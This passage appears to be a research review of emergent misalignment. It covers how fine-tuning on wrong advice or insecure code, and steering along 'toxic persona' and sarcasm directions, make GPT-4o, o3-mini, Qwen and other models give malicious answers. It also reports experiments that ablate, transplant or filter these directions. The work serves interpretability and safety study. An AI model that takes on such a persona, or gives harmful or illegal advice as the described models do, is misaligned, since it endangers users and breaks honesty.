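Five of the ten latents caused at least 15% misalignment when used alone. Four of these concern sarcasm or similar styles, and their directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, though not identical. So several different directions can make GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and the resulting behaviour varies. On a separate test, steering with latent 10 produced illegal recommendations in 54% of answers but no factual errors, while the sarcasm latents 31 and 55 produced factual errors in 22% and 18%. The scathing-review latent barely affected the main score, but it made the model rank job applicants' résumés wrongly 77% of the time.

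The misaligned fine-tunes also differ from one another. Models fine-tuned on wrong advice made factual errors in 61% to 92% of answers, far above the rate for any single latent, and Wang and colleagues conclude that no fine-tune matches any one latent's pattern of behaviour. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents 31 and 55, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent. The models' answers fit this pattern, with 4% to 14% satirical or absurd after training on obvious errors and at most 3% after training on subtle ones. Latent 10 is therefore better seen as one component the misaligned fine-tunes share than as everything they learned.

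Fine-tuning also weakened some latents. In a December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI examined the 1,000 that weakened most. Many of the useful ones relate to answering questions or giving advice. The latent that weakened most is most active on clear explanatory text and at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Steering along it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. But steering against such latents in the original GPT-4o often made it misaligned only to a limited extent. OpenAI infers that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it. The protective role of the assistant latents fits a rival account, in which bad data mainly erode the model's alignment.

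### Evidence that the direction is older than the fine-tunes

The autoencoder learned latent 10 from the pretrained model, and steering the original GPT-4o along it makes the model misaligned. To investigate why training on wrong car advice would strengthen a toxic persona, Wang and colleagues steered the original model along latent 10 and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice, so training on wrong advice can lower the loss by activating this latent more. As in the argument about GPT-2's gradients, a shared starting point could lead separate fine-tunes to change in the same way.

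However, the toxic persona feature could strengthen without being useful in itself. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) proposes that harmful features strengthen because their directions are close to those of features that the training data strengthen. Since a model has more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine of 0.2, adding one unit along the first also adds 0.2 units along the second. In several open models, the features of data that cause misalignment were closer to harmful features than the features of harmless data were, and removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. The loss experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because pushing the activations along the toxic persona direction would also move them slightly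 along the direction of a nearby useful feature.

Reinforcement learning provides a different kind of evidence because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, whereas a fine-tune on written answers might copy traces of malice from them. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for insecure code or for wrong advice on health, law or cars. Misalignment appeared in several of these fields but stayed at zero in the model trained on health, which never learned to earn the reward. In their reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". A score contains very little information about what an evil character is like, so the group suggests that the training drew on a representation the model already had. The autoencoder was built for GPT-4o, so the evidence from o3-mini is only behavioural.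 It is also consistent with the character having been learned in either pretraining or post-training.

The group repeated the fine-tuning on "helpful-only" models, which had no safety training. The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% for misalignment before this fine-tuning, mostly because of a few narrow failures such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on bad car advice raised its score to 63% and bad health advice raised it to 61%, compared with 59% and 62% for the ordinary GPT-4o. So misalignment doesn't arise merely because fine-tuning strips away safety training. In o3-mini, however, reinforcement learning had a stronger effect on the helpful-only version. The group attributes this to the model learning from its own answers, which makes the result depend more on how it behaves at the start.

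Misalignment also generally increased with the amount of pretraining, once models were large enough to stay coherent. The group guesses that this is because larger models generalise from fewer examples, though it could also be a sign that larger models have learned richer characters.

### Reversal with 120 examples

The misalignment was easy to reverse. The group took a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which had a misalignment score of 17.7%, and trained it further on secure code. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, the score was 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, a field its earlier fine-tuning had not covered, lowered the score to 0.5% in 35 steps.

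This quick recovery is easier to explain if fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism than if it built a large new one. But retraining on health advice did not undo the earlier training. Latent 10 fell but stayed above its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour also persisted to some extent after 180 steps. A small change that masked the misalignment would produce the same quick recovery, much as the edited robot policy still had its skill but had lost access to it.

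### What a negative result would have looked like

The dictionary contains only directions from the pretrained model, so the ranking could not have revealed a new one. If fine-tuning created the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the available latents covered only the first two axes, the first latent would rise by 0.6 and the remaining 0.8 would be left in the autoencoder's error. An experimenter would see an old latent become more active, even though most of the change lay outside the dictionary. With 2.1 million latents, the gaps are smaller, but the problem remains because only 64 can be active at once. One could check for this by measuring how much of each fine-tune's drift the latents reproduce and how much of it lies along latent 10.

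The ranking would also have had a tenth place even if the fine-tunes had nothing in common. A latent that rises by 0.9 in one of the nine models and not at all in the other eight has the same average rise, 0.1, as a latent that rises by 0.1 in all nine.

Other parts of the experiment could have failed but didn't. Latent 10 was more active in every misaligned fine-tune than in the fine-tunes on correct data. This includes the fine-tunes on subtly wrong advice, which were not used to rank the latents. At least one of the 1,000 candidates also made GPT-4o harmful while leaving it coherent. Choosing the best of 1,000 inflates the top score, but could hardly account for a score of 57% by itself. Wang and colleagues also report that a single misaligned fine-tune is enough to find the most relevant latents. When they ranked latents on the training data instead of the test questions, latent 10 came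 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, still very high among 2.1 million. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction recurs across fine-tunes of GPT-4o.

It is less certain whether the fine-tunes depend on the "toxic persona" feature, latent 10. Steering against this latent subtracts a fixed amount even where it is barely active, which can push a model past its starting point. Strengthening the assistant latent also removed the misalignment, though that latent does not seem to cause it. Ablation would be a better test because it removes only the activation that is present. The cleanest way to test where the directions come from is to fix them before any fine-tuning, as Nadaf did with a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B.

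### Persona features in four open models

A group at the University of Bonn repeated much of the analysis on models with public weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Misalignment rates on the standard eight questions ranged from 17% to 35%. The group compared each misaligned fine-tune with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field itself would cancel out.

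From the 200 features that rose most in each field, they picked 25 to 39 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant. About 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering.

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
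| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

To ease the concern that the chosen features were lucky finds, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the pool that fine-tuning had strongly raised. These caused misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So steering with an arbitrary feature, even one that fine-tuning has strengthened, rarely makes a model malicious. How much a feature rose did not predict how well it steered, so a rise alone is poor evidence that a feature causes misalignment.

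Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. But the strongest feature differed between models, and only Gemma 3's closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. Features that were effective at causing misalignment were also not always effective at reversing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to re-align the fine-tunes across all three fields. Models with different bases therefore seem to share a family of features rather than a single direction.

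### Tracing the features to web pages

To find what kind of pretraining text these features may have come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly, on average, they activated each of 23 features that caused misalignment. The documents came from the training corpus of a recent OLMo model because the four models' own data are not public. Some features were most active on pages about fictional villains, others on accounts of domination and coercive control. Sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any subject.

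This kind of data attribution shows which documents activate a feature, but not which documents caused the model to learn it. Finding that out would require pretraining a model with and without the documents. The group instead fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents, which takes less compute. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not reliably become misaligned. For three features, the group selected the most suitable documents, gave each a matching question and removed web clutter while keeping the human wording. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with human-written data, which made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned but hardly activated latent 10.

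The results changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. When Gemma 3 was trained on 1,000 of these pairs, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned and 9.6% were incoherent. Pairs based on Gemma 3's villain feature also worked in Gemma 2, making 10.8% of its answers misaligned. Under the same settings, pairs inspired by random documents made 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, so both the content and the form of the training data matter. One interpretation the group offers is that the character comes from pretraining and fine-tuning attaches it to the role of the assistant, which would explain both effects. Answers written in an assistant's voice would do this efficiently, while a web page about a villain would activate the character without making it the one who answers the user.

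## One subspace in three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B

OpenAI's group found the toxic persona feature by comparing misaligned models with the original. Nadaf instead first extracted a small subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved it, then trained models on bad advice to test whether they needed this subspace to become misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations during training, the misalignment rate stayed at zero. Removing it from the weight updates made no difference.

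### One answer, two descriptions of its author

The usual recipe for a trait direction needs a model that will act out the trait. Nadaf's method only needs the model to read. It has four steps, repeated for medicine, finance, sports and code:

1. The model answers 12 questions under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation).
2. The model processes each answer twice more. One system prompt describes "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", the other a cautious and helpful writer. The wording of the descriptions varies from question to question.
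3. The experimenter averages the activations over the tokens of the answer and subtracts the "cautious" average from the "reckless" one.
4. Twelve questions and 24 middle layers give 288 difference vectors. The four perpendicular directions that best fit these vectors span the persona subspace for that domain.

The answer is the same both times, token for token, so the difference can't come from its content. A refusal like that of gpt-oss-20b would not stop the method, because it doesn't involve asking the model to write anything evil. But the difference shows only that the model registers how the prompt describes the writer. Finding out whether this affects the model's own behaviour requires an intervention.

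### Overlap across domains

The persona subspaces of the four domains overlap a good deal. The overlap share (average squared cosine) was 0.513 across the six pairs of domains, which corresponds to angles of roughly 45 degrees. The chance level is 0.00078. The pairs ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports.

Two control contrasts show that this chance level is too easy to beat. Nadaf repeated the procedure with system prompts that differed in style (such as formal versus casual) or in topic. To compare the three kinds of contrast, Nadaf combined the four domains of each kind into an eight-dimensional core.

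| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Random subspaces | 0.00078 | 0.00156 |

The topic subspaces overlap almost as much as the persona subspaces, so most of the 657-fold excess over chance is not specific to personas. Many systematic changes to a system prompt apparently shift the activations in similar ways across domains. The style subspaces overlap even more, presumably because formal writing is similar in medicine and in code.

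The last column is more informative because it shows that the persona subspace is not only a kind of style. About 82% of its core lies outside the style core. The overlap of 0.182 is below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance, but more than a hundred times the chance level. Reckless authors also write somewhat differently from careful ones, and the subspace includes some of that difference.

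### Three fine-tunes that drift the same way

Nadaf tested whether misaligned fine-tunes of this model change in similar ways, using three LoRA fine-tunes that Turner and colleagues published in 2025. These were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Nadaf computed each fine-tune's drift, subtracted a component that any set of drifts would share, and compared what was left. The resulting sharing index, which has the scale of a cosine, averaged 0.90 and stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 in all 24 layers. Random adapters of matching size reached 0.11.

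The index of 0.90 is higher than the cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 that Drake and Eberstadt found between repeated runs on the same data. But they compared misalignment directions, whereas a drift also contains any harmless features the three datasets share, such as their question-and-answer format. Random adapters contain no learned features, so they don't control for this. Three fine-tunes on good advice would be a better control. The index is also unwhitened, and Drake and Eberstadt found much lower overlaps with a whitened measure.

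The index also does not measure how much of the shared drift lies in the persona subspace, because it compares the fine-tunes only with one another. The evidence that the fine-tunes use this subspace comes from the interventions.

Nadaf also tested whether one domain's training affects another's questions, using a log-probability margin as the measure. Each of 195 test items pairs a question with a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length. The margin is

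M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer),

in units called nats. A rise of one nat makes the misaligned answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one. Fine-tuning on financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats, and fine-tuning on medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. These figures are hard to interpret without a harmless control on the same questions. Across the whole set, even fine-tuning on insecure code with an educational purpose raised the margin by about 35 nats.

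### The first step of training

In GPT-2, the gradient at the shared starting point suggested why separate fine-tunes might change in similar ways. Nadaf checked this in Qwen by computing the cosine between the first training step on each dataset and the direction in the weights that raises the margin fastest.

| First step on | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
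| The same code with an educational purpose | 0.018 |
| Harmless chat | 0.024 |
| Insecure code with answers shuffled among the questions | 0.032 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The cosines are small, but they are thousands of times larger than a random direction would give in a space of about 10 billion dimensions. The first step on every real text raises the margin, and harmless chat raises it more than insecure code does. Bad intent still makes a difference when the code is identical, since the insecure version raised the margin more than the educational version for 69% of the questions, though on average only by about 7%.

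The common starting point therefore helps explain why fine-tunes of one base model shift the same answers, but it explains little of why only some of them become misaligned. The first training step is also a poor predictor of the final weights, since the complete weight changes of the three published fine-tunes had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.004 with the margin's gradient.

### Removing the subspace while the model learns

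For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate four-dimensional persona subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. While training on risky financial advice, Nadaf ablated the subspace on every pass, which also stopped the gradient from flowing back through its directions. Nadaf switched the ablation off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace.

The table gives misalignment rates on 83 questions, not counting answers that merely repeat bad advice on the training topic.

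| Intervention | No intervention | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed from the activations of a finished fine-tune | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Added to the activations of the untouched model | 0.0% | up to 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Removed from weight updates throughout training | 26.7% | 26.6% | not tested |

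Removing the subspace during training had a similar effect in several variants. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02% with the removal and 25.3% without it. When the training topic was extreme sports, the removal reduced the rate from 25.9% to zero. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant role, with an average cosine of 0.565. When Nadaf excluded that overlap and removed only the rest of the subspace, the rate was again zero.

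The random control is weaker than it looks. A random four-dimensional subspace contains about 0.08% of an activation vector's squared length, and the model uses the persona subspace much more heavily. Removing the persona subspace therefore disturbs the model more, whatever that subspace represents. A fairer control would remove a different subspace that the model uses just as much, but Nadaf did not run one.

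### The lost financial advice

The intervention also removed the behaviour the model was supposed to learn, which was giving bad financial advice. It reduced the share of bad advice in the model's answers on finance from 90% to zero. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss.

Giving reckless financial advice may be part of the broader trait, in which case nobody could remove one and keep the other. Nadaf considers this plausible, but also allows that the removal may have destroyed the model's ability to represent any bad character. In other experiments, Nadaf used a set of 120 prompts that test, among other things, whether a model can still write a convincing villain. Those prompts would help to decide between the two explanations, but Nadaf did not use them in this experiment.

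Another possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice during training, when the subspace was removed from its activations, but stopped when the subspace was restored for testing. One test with the subspace still removed would check this.

The measure of narrow behaviour can't resolve the question because it uses the same alignment score as the misalignment rate, so anything that raises the scores of all answers will push both measures to zero. A fine-tune on good medical advice kept its behaviour completely under the same intervention, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

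The result also doesn't mean that every push against the trait during training will help. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from a misalignment direction, rather than removing it, can make misalignment worse.

### Removal after training, and injection

Removing the subspace from a finished fine-tune while it generated answers cut misalignment by only 36%, with a confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Perhaps the model needs these directions to acquire the trait but can express it through others afterwards. The intervention may also have been too weak, since it acted at only three of the 48 layers. Removing the subspace at every layer would show how much of the remaining misalignment depends on it.

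Adding the subspace's leading direction to the original model's activations had a strong effect. Nadaf measured the size of the addition at each of the three layers as a fraction of the typical activation length.

| Push | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction | Coherent, persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
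| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98% |

At 0.30, the model was misaligned more often than the fine-tune on bad financial advice. At 0.50, fewer than 5% of its answers were coherent, though most of those were misaligned. The exact rates depend on the counting rule. The answers that give 45.4% give 58.3% if all answers have equal weight and those on the training topic are included. Under either rule, the rate rises with the size of the push.

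So the instruction-tuned model already had a direction that could make it misaligned, and Nadaf found it without using any misaligned fine-tune. This is stronger evidence than the ranking of features in GPT-4o that the direction existed before misaligned fine-tuning.

### The same subspace in the weights

To test the subspace in the weights, Nadaf trained adapters only on the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the output matrices of the attention step and the MLP. Each training step left out the persona component of the update to B, the LoRA matrix whose columns are the directions it can write:

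∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspaces of all three layers, up to 12 dimensions in total. This had no visible effect on misalignment, which was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without. The model also learned to give bad financial advice about as well as before, in 82% of its answers on finance compared with 80%.

The reverse filter kept only the persona component of each update. Misalignment still reached 11.5%, and half of the finance answers were bad advice. Writing to these 12 dimensions is therefore enough to produce a good part of the misalignment, but misalignment can also arise without it.

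Nadaf next subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of the three published fine-tunes. This component made up only 0.3% of each change. If this share refers to squared size, as in Nadaf's other chance levels, a random 12-dimensional subspace would contain about 0.23%, so the changes wrote to the persona directions in the stream only slightly more than expected by chance. The subtraction lowered the margin by at most 0.15 nats, while each fine-tune had raised it by roughly 30 nats.

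A third experiment edited the untouched model itself. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the algebra for such an edit. If a matrix W adds Wz to the residual stream, removing the direction d from that output gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z,

so replacing W with W − ddᵀW has the same effect permanently. Nadaf did this for all the persona directions, in the six matrices that write to the stream at layers 18, 24 and 30.

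Repeating the extraction on the edited model recovered nearly the same subspace, with about 97% of it inside the space that the edit was meant to clear. The edit left 90 of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream unchanged, and these could still write along the persona directions. Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed, but there was no further training in which it could have done so.

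When the persona direction was added to the edited model's activations, the margin began to rise at the same dose as before the edit, and rose slightly more steeply. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the edit suppressed the trait without removing it. But this is a weak test of the edit, which changed what six matrices write, because the effect of the injection depends on how later layers read the direction. Even a model that no longer wrote along the direction at all could still respond to the injection.

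Another edit tried to remove the general disposition while sparing the ability to portray a villain, but if anything it harmed that ability more. All the edits after training assumed that the directions found in the activations are also the ones to remove from the output of the matrices, so their failures count more as one result than as three. Nadaf also judged these edits only by margins and did not have the edited models write any answers.

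### Why a trait can be easy to find but hard to subtract

The assumption can fail, for example, in a stream with two coordinates. Suppose the persona direction is u = (1, 0). In an early layer, fine-tuning makes a matrix write b = (0, 1), which has no persona component. A later layer that fine-tuning left unchanged adds three times the second coordinate to the first, so the stream changes by (3, 1), mostly along the persona direction.

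An experimenter can easily find the persona direction in the activations after the later layer, and removing it there deletes the 3. But subtracting the persona component from the weight change has no effect, because b has no persona component. Filtering that component out of the weight updates during training fails for the same reason.

More generally, let the matrix J contain the derivatives that describe how later layers transform a small change in the stream. Writing b then changes the activation along u by

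u·(Jb) = (Jᵀu)·b.

The direction to remove from the weight change is therefore Jᵀu rather than u. In the example, J has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), so Jᵀu = (1, 3), and its dot product with b is 3, as it should be. Nadaf points out that one backward pass per question would be enough to compute the corresponding direction in the weights, but did not try it. It may not work perfectly, because J differs from text to text. Adila and colleagues also warn that the link between weight changes and activation shifts may not hold for large changes.

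This is consistent with the successful negation of toxicity in GPT-2. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a whole task vector, which includes b whatever its direction, while Nadaf subtracted 0.3% of one. Nadaf does not report the comparable experiment, which would be to subtract the entire medical task vector from the financial fine-tune and test whether that fine-tune becomes less misaligned.

### Where the fine-tunes do write

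The fine-tunes may still share directions in the weights other than the persona directions. To look for them, Nadaf took the four main output directions of each published fine-tune's weight changes and found the eight directions that best summarise all three sets. In a new fine-tune on risky financial advice, 17% of the squared size of the B matrices lay in this eight-dimensional "write core", compared with 0.16% for a random subspace of that size.

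This is good evidence that separate fine-tunes write to some of the same directions. But one of the three fine-tunes behind the core also learned from risky financial advice, so part of the agreement may come from the topic. Nadaf did not check whether a fine-tune on good advice might also write to those directions.

Preventing a new fine-tune from writing to the core had a modest effect. The margin fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same size, and the misalignment rate fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at writing villains and other bad authors on request, which did not happen with the random constraint. Blocking the core should have done more if it were the main route to misalignment, so the model can apparently learn the trait by writing outside the core.

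Nadaf never removed the write core from a finished fine-tune, although it is a much more promising target than the persona directions. Removing it might disrupt the model's predictions on ordinary text, since a small change in the weights along the core's directions alters those predictions about seven times as much as an equally small change along random ones. Nadaf regards the write core and the persona subspace as two sides of one structure but did not measure their overlap, so how closely they are related is unknown.

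### Adding four fine-tunes, or training on four datasets

If bad advice in one field makes the model infer that the advice comes from a bad character, bad advice in several fields should be stronger evidence for this. Nadaf tested this by training one LoRA jointly on insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice, about 230,000 tokens in all. For comparison, Nadaf trained a separate LoRA on each of the four fields, with a quarter as many tokens each, and added their weight changes together without further training, using the task arithmetic of Ilharco and colleagues.

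The main measure, which Nadaf chose in advance, was the rise in the log-probability of the misaligned answers alone. The result for the other half of the margin was different.

| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Rise in the full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on four fields | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four separate LoRAs added | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on four harmless datasets | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |
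| Financial advice alone, a quarter of the data | 122.8 | 78.5 | 44.2 |

On the chosen measure, joint training outperforms the sum by 12.6 nats, with an interval of 9.3 to 16.0. On the full margin, it falls short of the sum by 9.2 nats, an equally reliable difference. The sign changes because joint training also raised the log-probability of the aligned answers by 21.8 nats more than the sum did.

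Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data over more fields makes a model more misaligned, but the full margin, which seems the better measure of whether a model prefers misaligned answers, doesn't support this. Joint training raised the margin no more than financial advice alone did with a quarter of the data. The rise for misaligned answers is mostly not about misalignment, since harmless data produced 115 of the 128 nats. Nadaf did not identify the cause, but one possible reason is that both kinds of answer came from the three published fine-tunes, so training on similar text could make answers in that style more likely.

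The sum, however, raised the full margin more than any of its four parts, whose individual effects ranged from 38 to 44 nats. One would expect this if the weight changes shared a component that adds up, though the gain is far smaller than the four effects added together.

The models' own answers also don't show whether merging or joint training makes the model behave worse, because Nadaf reports no misalignment rate for the added LoRAs. The jointly trained model was misaligned in 26.9% of its answers, compared with 1.0% after joint training on harmless data, so the bad content clearly matters. But the rate was higher after training on financial advice alone (29.9%) and on code and financial advice together (41.0%).

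### One model, already trained as an assistant

All these results come from one model, fine-tuned only with LoRA. The model also doesn't show the contrast between insecure and educational code that first defined emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version of the same code. The causal tests used bad advice, which has a much stronger effect on this model, so they don't show whether insecure code works through the same subspace.

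Nadaf extracted the subspace from a checkpoint that had already gone through post-training, so the subspace may have come from either pretraining or post-training. Its overlap with the assistant direction makes it plausible that post-training played a role. Evil directions did appear early in the pretraining of OLMo-3, but that is a different model, and the group that found them used a different method.

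The most direct test would be to repeat the extraction on the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-14B. The method only requires the model to read a text with two descriptions of its author, which a pretrained model can do. If the same subspace appeared there, one could add it to the instruction-tuned model and see whether it causes as much misalignment as the original.

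## Transplanting a misalignment direction between Qwen2.5 models

Nadaf tested the persona subspace in the checkpoint it came from and in that checkpoint's own fine-tunes. Drake and Eberstadt moved a misalignment direction further, between checkpoints of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only their pretraining. This made the receiving model misaligned in only about 3% of its answers. Drake and Eberstadt also extracted a direction for each of four harmful training sets, and these directions were far less similar than Nadaf's sharing index of 0.90 would suggest.

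### The transplant

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned checkpoint on insecure code, using LoRA at rank 32. On the standard eight questions, the instruction-tuned checkpoint gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after fine-tuning, and the pretrained one 1.8%. To get a misalignment direction for each fine-tune, they subtracted the mean activation over its aligned answers from the mean over its misaligned ones. They did not prompt the models to play a villain, so each direction reflects how the fine-tune itself misbehaves.

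They then added the direction to a different model's activations at one late layer. The controls were random directions of the same length.

| Receiving model | Source of the direction | Untouched | Random direction | Misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | Insecure-code fine-tune of the instruction-tuned checkpoint | 0.55% | 0.90% | 3.55% |
| Fine-tune on secure code | Insecure-code fine-tune of the pretrained checkpoint | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3.35% |

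Each rate comes from 2,000 answers. With three further training seeds, the misalignment direction produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time and random directions about 1.1% (roughly 23 and 9 answers in 800). A fourth seed could not be used because its fine-tune gave only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to compute a direction. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. A direction for sentiment produced misaligned answers only 0.38% of the time. About a third of the answers were incoherent at this strength. Among the coherent ones, the rates in the table rise to 4.9% and 5.2%, while every control stays at or below 1.1%.

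The direction can cause misalignment in a model that never saw the harmful data, but the effect is small. Nadaf's direction made as many as 45% of the 14B model's answers misaligned. That experiment used different questions and applied the direction at three layers instead of one, so the two figures don't show which direction is more effective.

The transplant also doesn't test whether the models must share a base, because they all come from the same pretrained checkpoint. The vector therefore needs no translation, as in OLMo-3.

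### Why test the direction in a second model?

Drake and Eberstadt say they needed a second model because the source, the pretrained checkpoint, could not express the trait. When they steered it along the direction, it mostly became incoherent. They think a model can represent misalignment without being able to express it fluently, so a transplant tests the direction in a model that can.

The paper's results contradict this explanation. The pretrained checkpoint gave 71 misaligned answers as the receiving model in the first row of the table. In another experiment with recalibrated strengths, it again became misaligned under steering, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. If anything, post-training seems to have made the models harder to steer, as DPO did in OLMo-3. The transplant is still good evidence that the direction causes misalignment, but it doesn't show a gap between what the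 pretrained model represents and what it can express.

The pretrained checkpoint's activations also distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones. Given the activations for one of each, a classifier ranked the misaligned answer higher about 89% of the time. This figure ranged from 84% to 93% across directions from four seeds, and fell to chance with shuffled labels. Alone, this would be weak evidence for a pre-existing trait, because any good language model should represent whether a text is malicious. Together with the first row of the transplant results, it suggests that the direction already had a meaning and an effect before post-training. Drake and Eberstadt don't claim that the direction comes purely from human writing, since recent pretraining data may include text by aligned assistants.

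### Four training sets and their directions

To find out whether different harmful data lead to the same direction, Drake and Eberstadt compared fine-tunes on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The whitened cosines between their misalignment directions were low:

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Medical | – | 0.12 | 0.10 |
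| Financial | – | – | 0.04 |

All six values were above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment, so the directions have something in common. But directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, which Drake and Eberstadt treat as the ceiling. This ceiling is fair only if those cosines are whitened too, because whitening can lower a cosine substantially.

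The similarity between directions also depends on the starting checkpoint. The insecure-code directions from the pretrained and instruction-tuned lineages had a raw cosine of about 0.80 but a whitened cosine of 0.31. Starting from a different checkpoint reduced the whitened cosine about as much as switching from code to medical advice.

The code direction came from a LoRA and the other three from full fine-tunes. This difference probably doesn't explain the low overlaps, since the closest pair, code and medical advice, has one direction from each method.

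Ablation tests whether these differences matter for behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt used a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction in a band of late layers reduced this to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the model's own direction at every layer reduced it to 3.1% but also made the model less coherent. Ablating the code direction did not remove the misalignment, even though code was the closest of the other three training sets.

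This is roughly what we would expect from a cosine of 0.27, since removing one direction would take away only 0.27², or about 7%, of the squared length of the other. However, ablation acts on the raw activations, where the cosine may be higher.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. As Nadaf recounts, Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that ablating a direction extracted from one misaligned LoRA fine-tune removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two others trained on different data. The raw cosine similarities between the fine-tunes' directions were mostly above 0.8.

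### Comparison with the 0.90 at 14B

Both studies include medical, financial and sports advice, but they measured different things. This accounts for much of the gap between Nadaf's sharing index of 0.90 and the whitened cosines of 0.03 to 0.27.

Nadaf compared drifts (average shifts from the base), and Drake and Eberstadt compared contrasts between misaligned and aligned answers. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations represents the style of an advice column, and the other two represent different kinds of malice. Relative to the base, the activations of two fine-tunes might shift as follows:

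| | Aligned answers | Misaligned answers | Average shift | Misaligned minus aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Sports | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |

The two fine-tunes' average shifts point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 16/17 (about 0.94), even though their misalignment directions are perpendicular.

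If fine-tuning makes every answer slightly more callous, including those the judge passes as aligned, the contrast between answers subtracts out that change. The contrast can therefore understate how much of the trait two fine-tunes share, while an average shift can overstate it.

Whitening accounts for another large part of the gap. Nadaf's index is unwhitened, and the financial and sports directions at 32B agree at 0.57 without whitening but only 0.04 with it. It isn't clear which version is better, because the dominant axes that whitening scales down may also affect behaviour. The failed ablation with the code direction favours the whitened version, but the successful ablations by Soligo and colleagues favour the unwhitened one.

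Another difference is that Nadaf's three fine-tunes were all LoRAs, while Drake and Eberstadt used full fine-tuning for the same three subjects. When they rebuilt the medical fine-tune's weight change starting from its largest components, misalignment returned gradually as they added more, so it was spread over many components. LoRA restricts the weight change to fewer components, which may make separate fine-tunes more alike.

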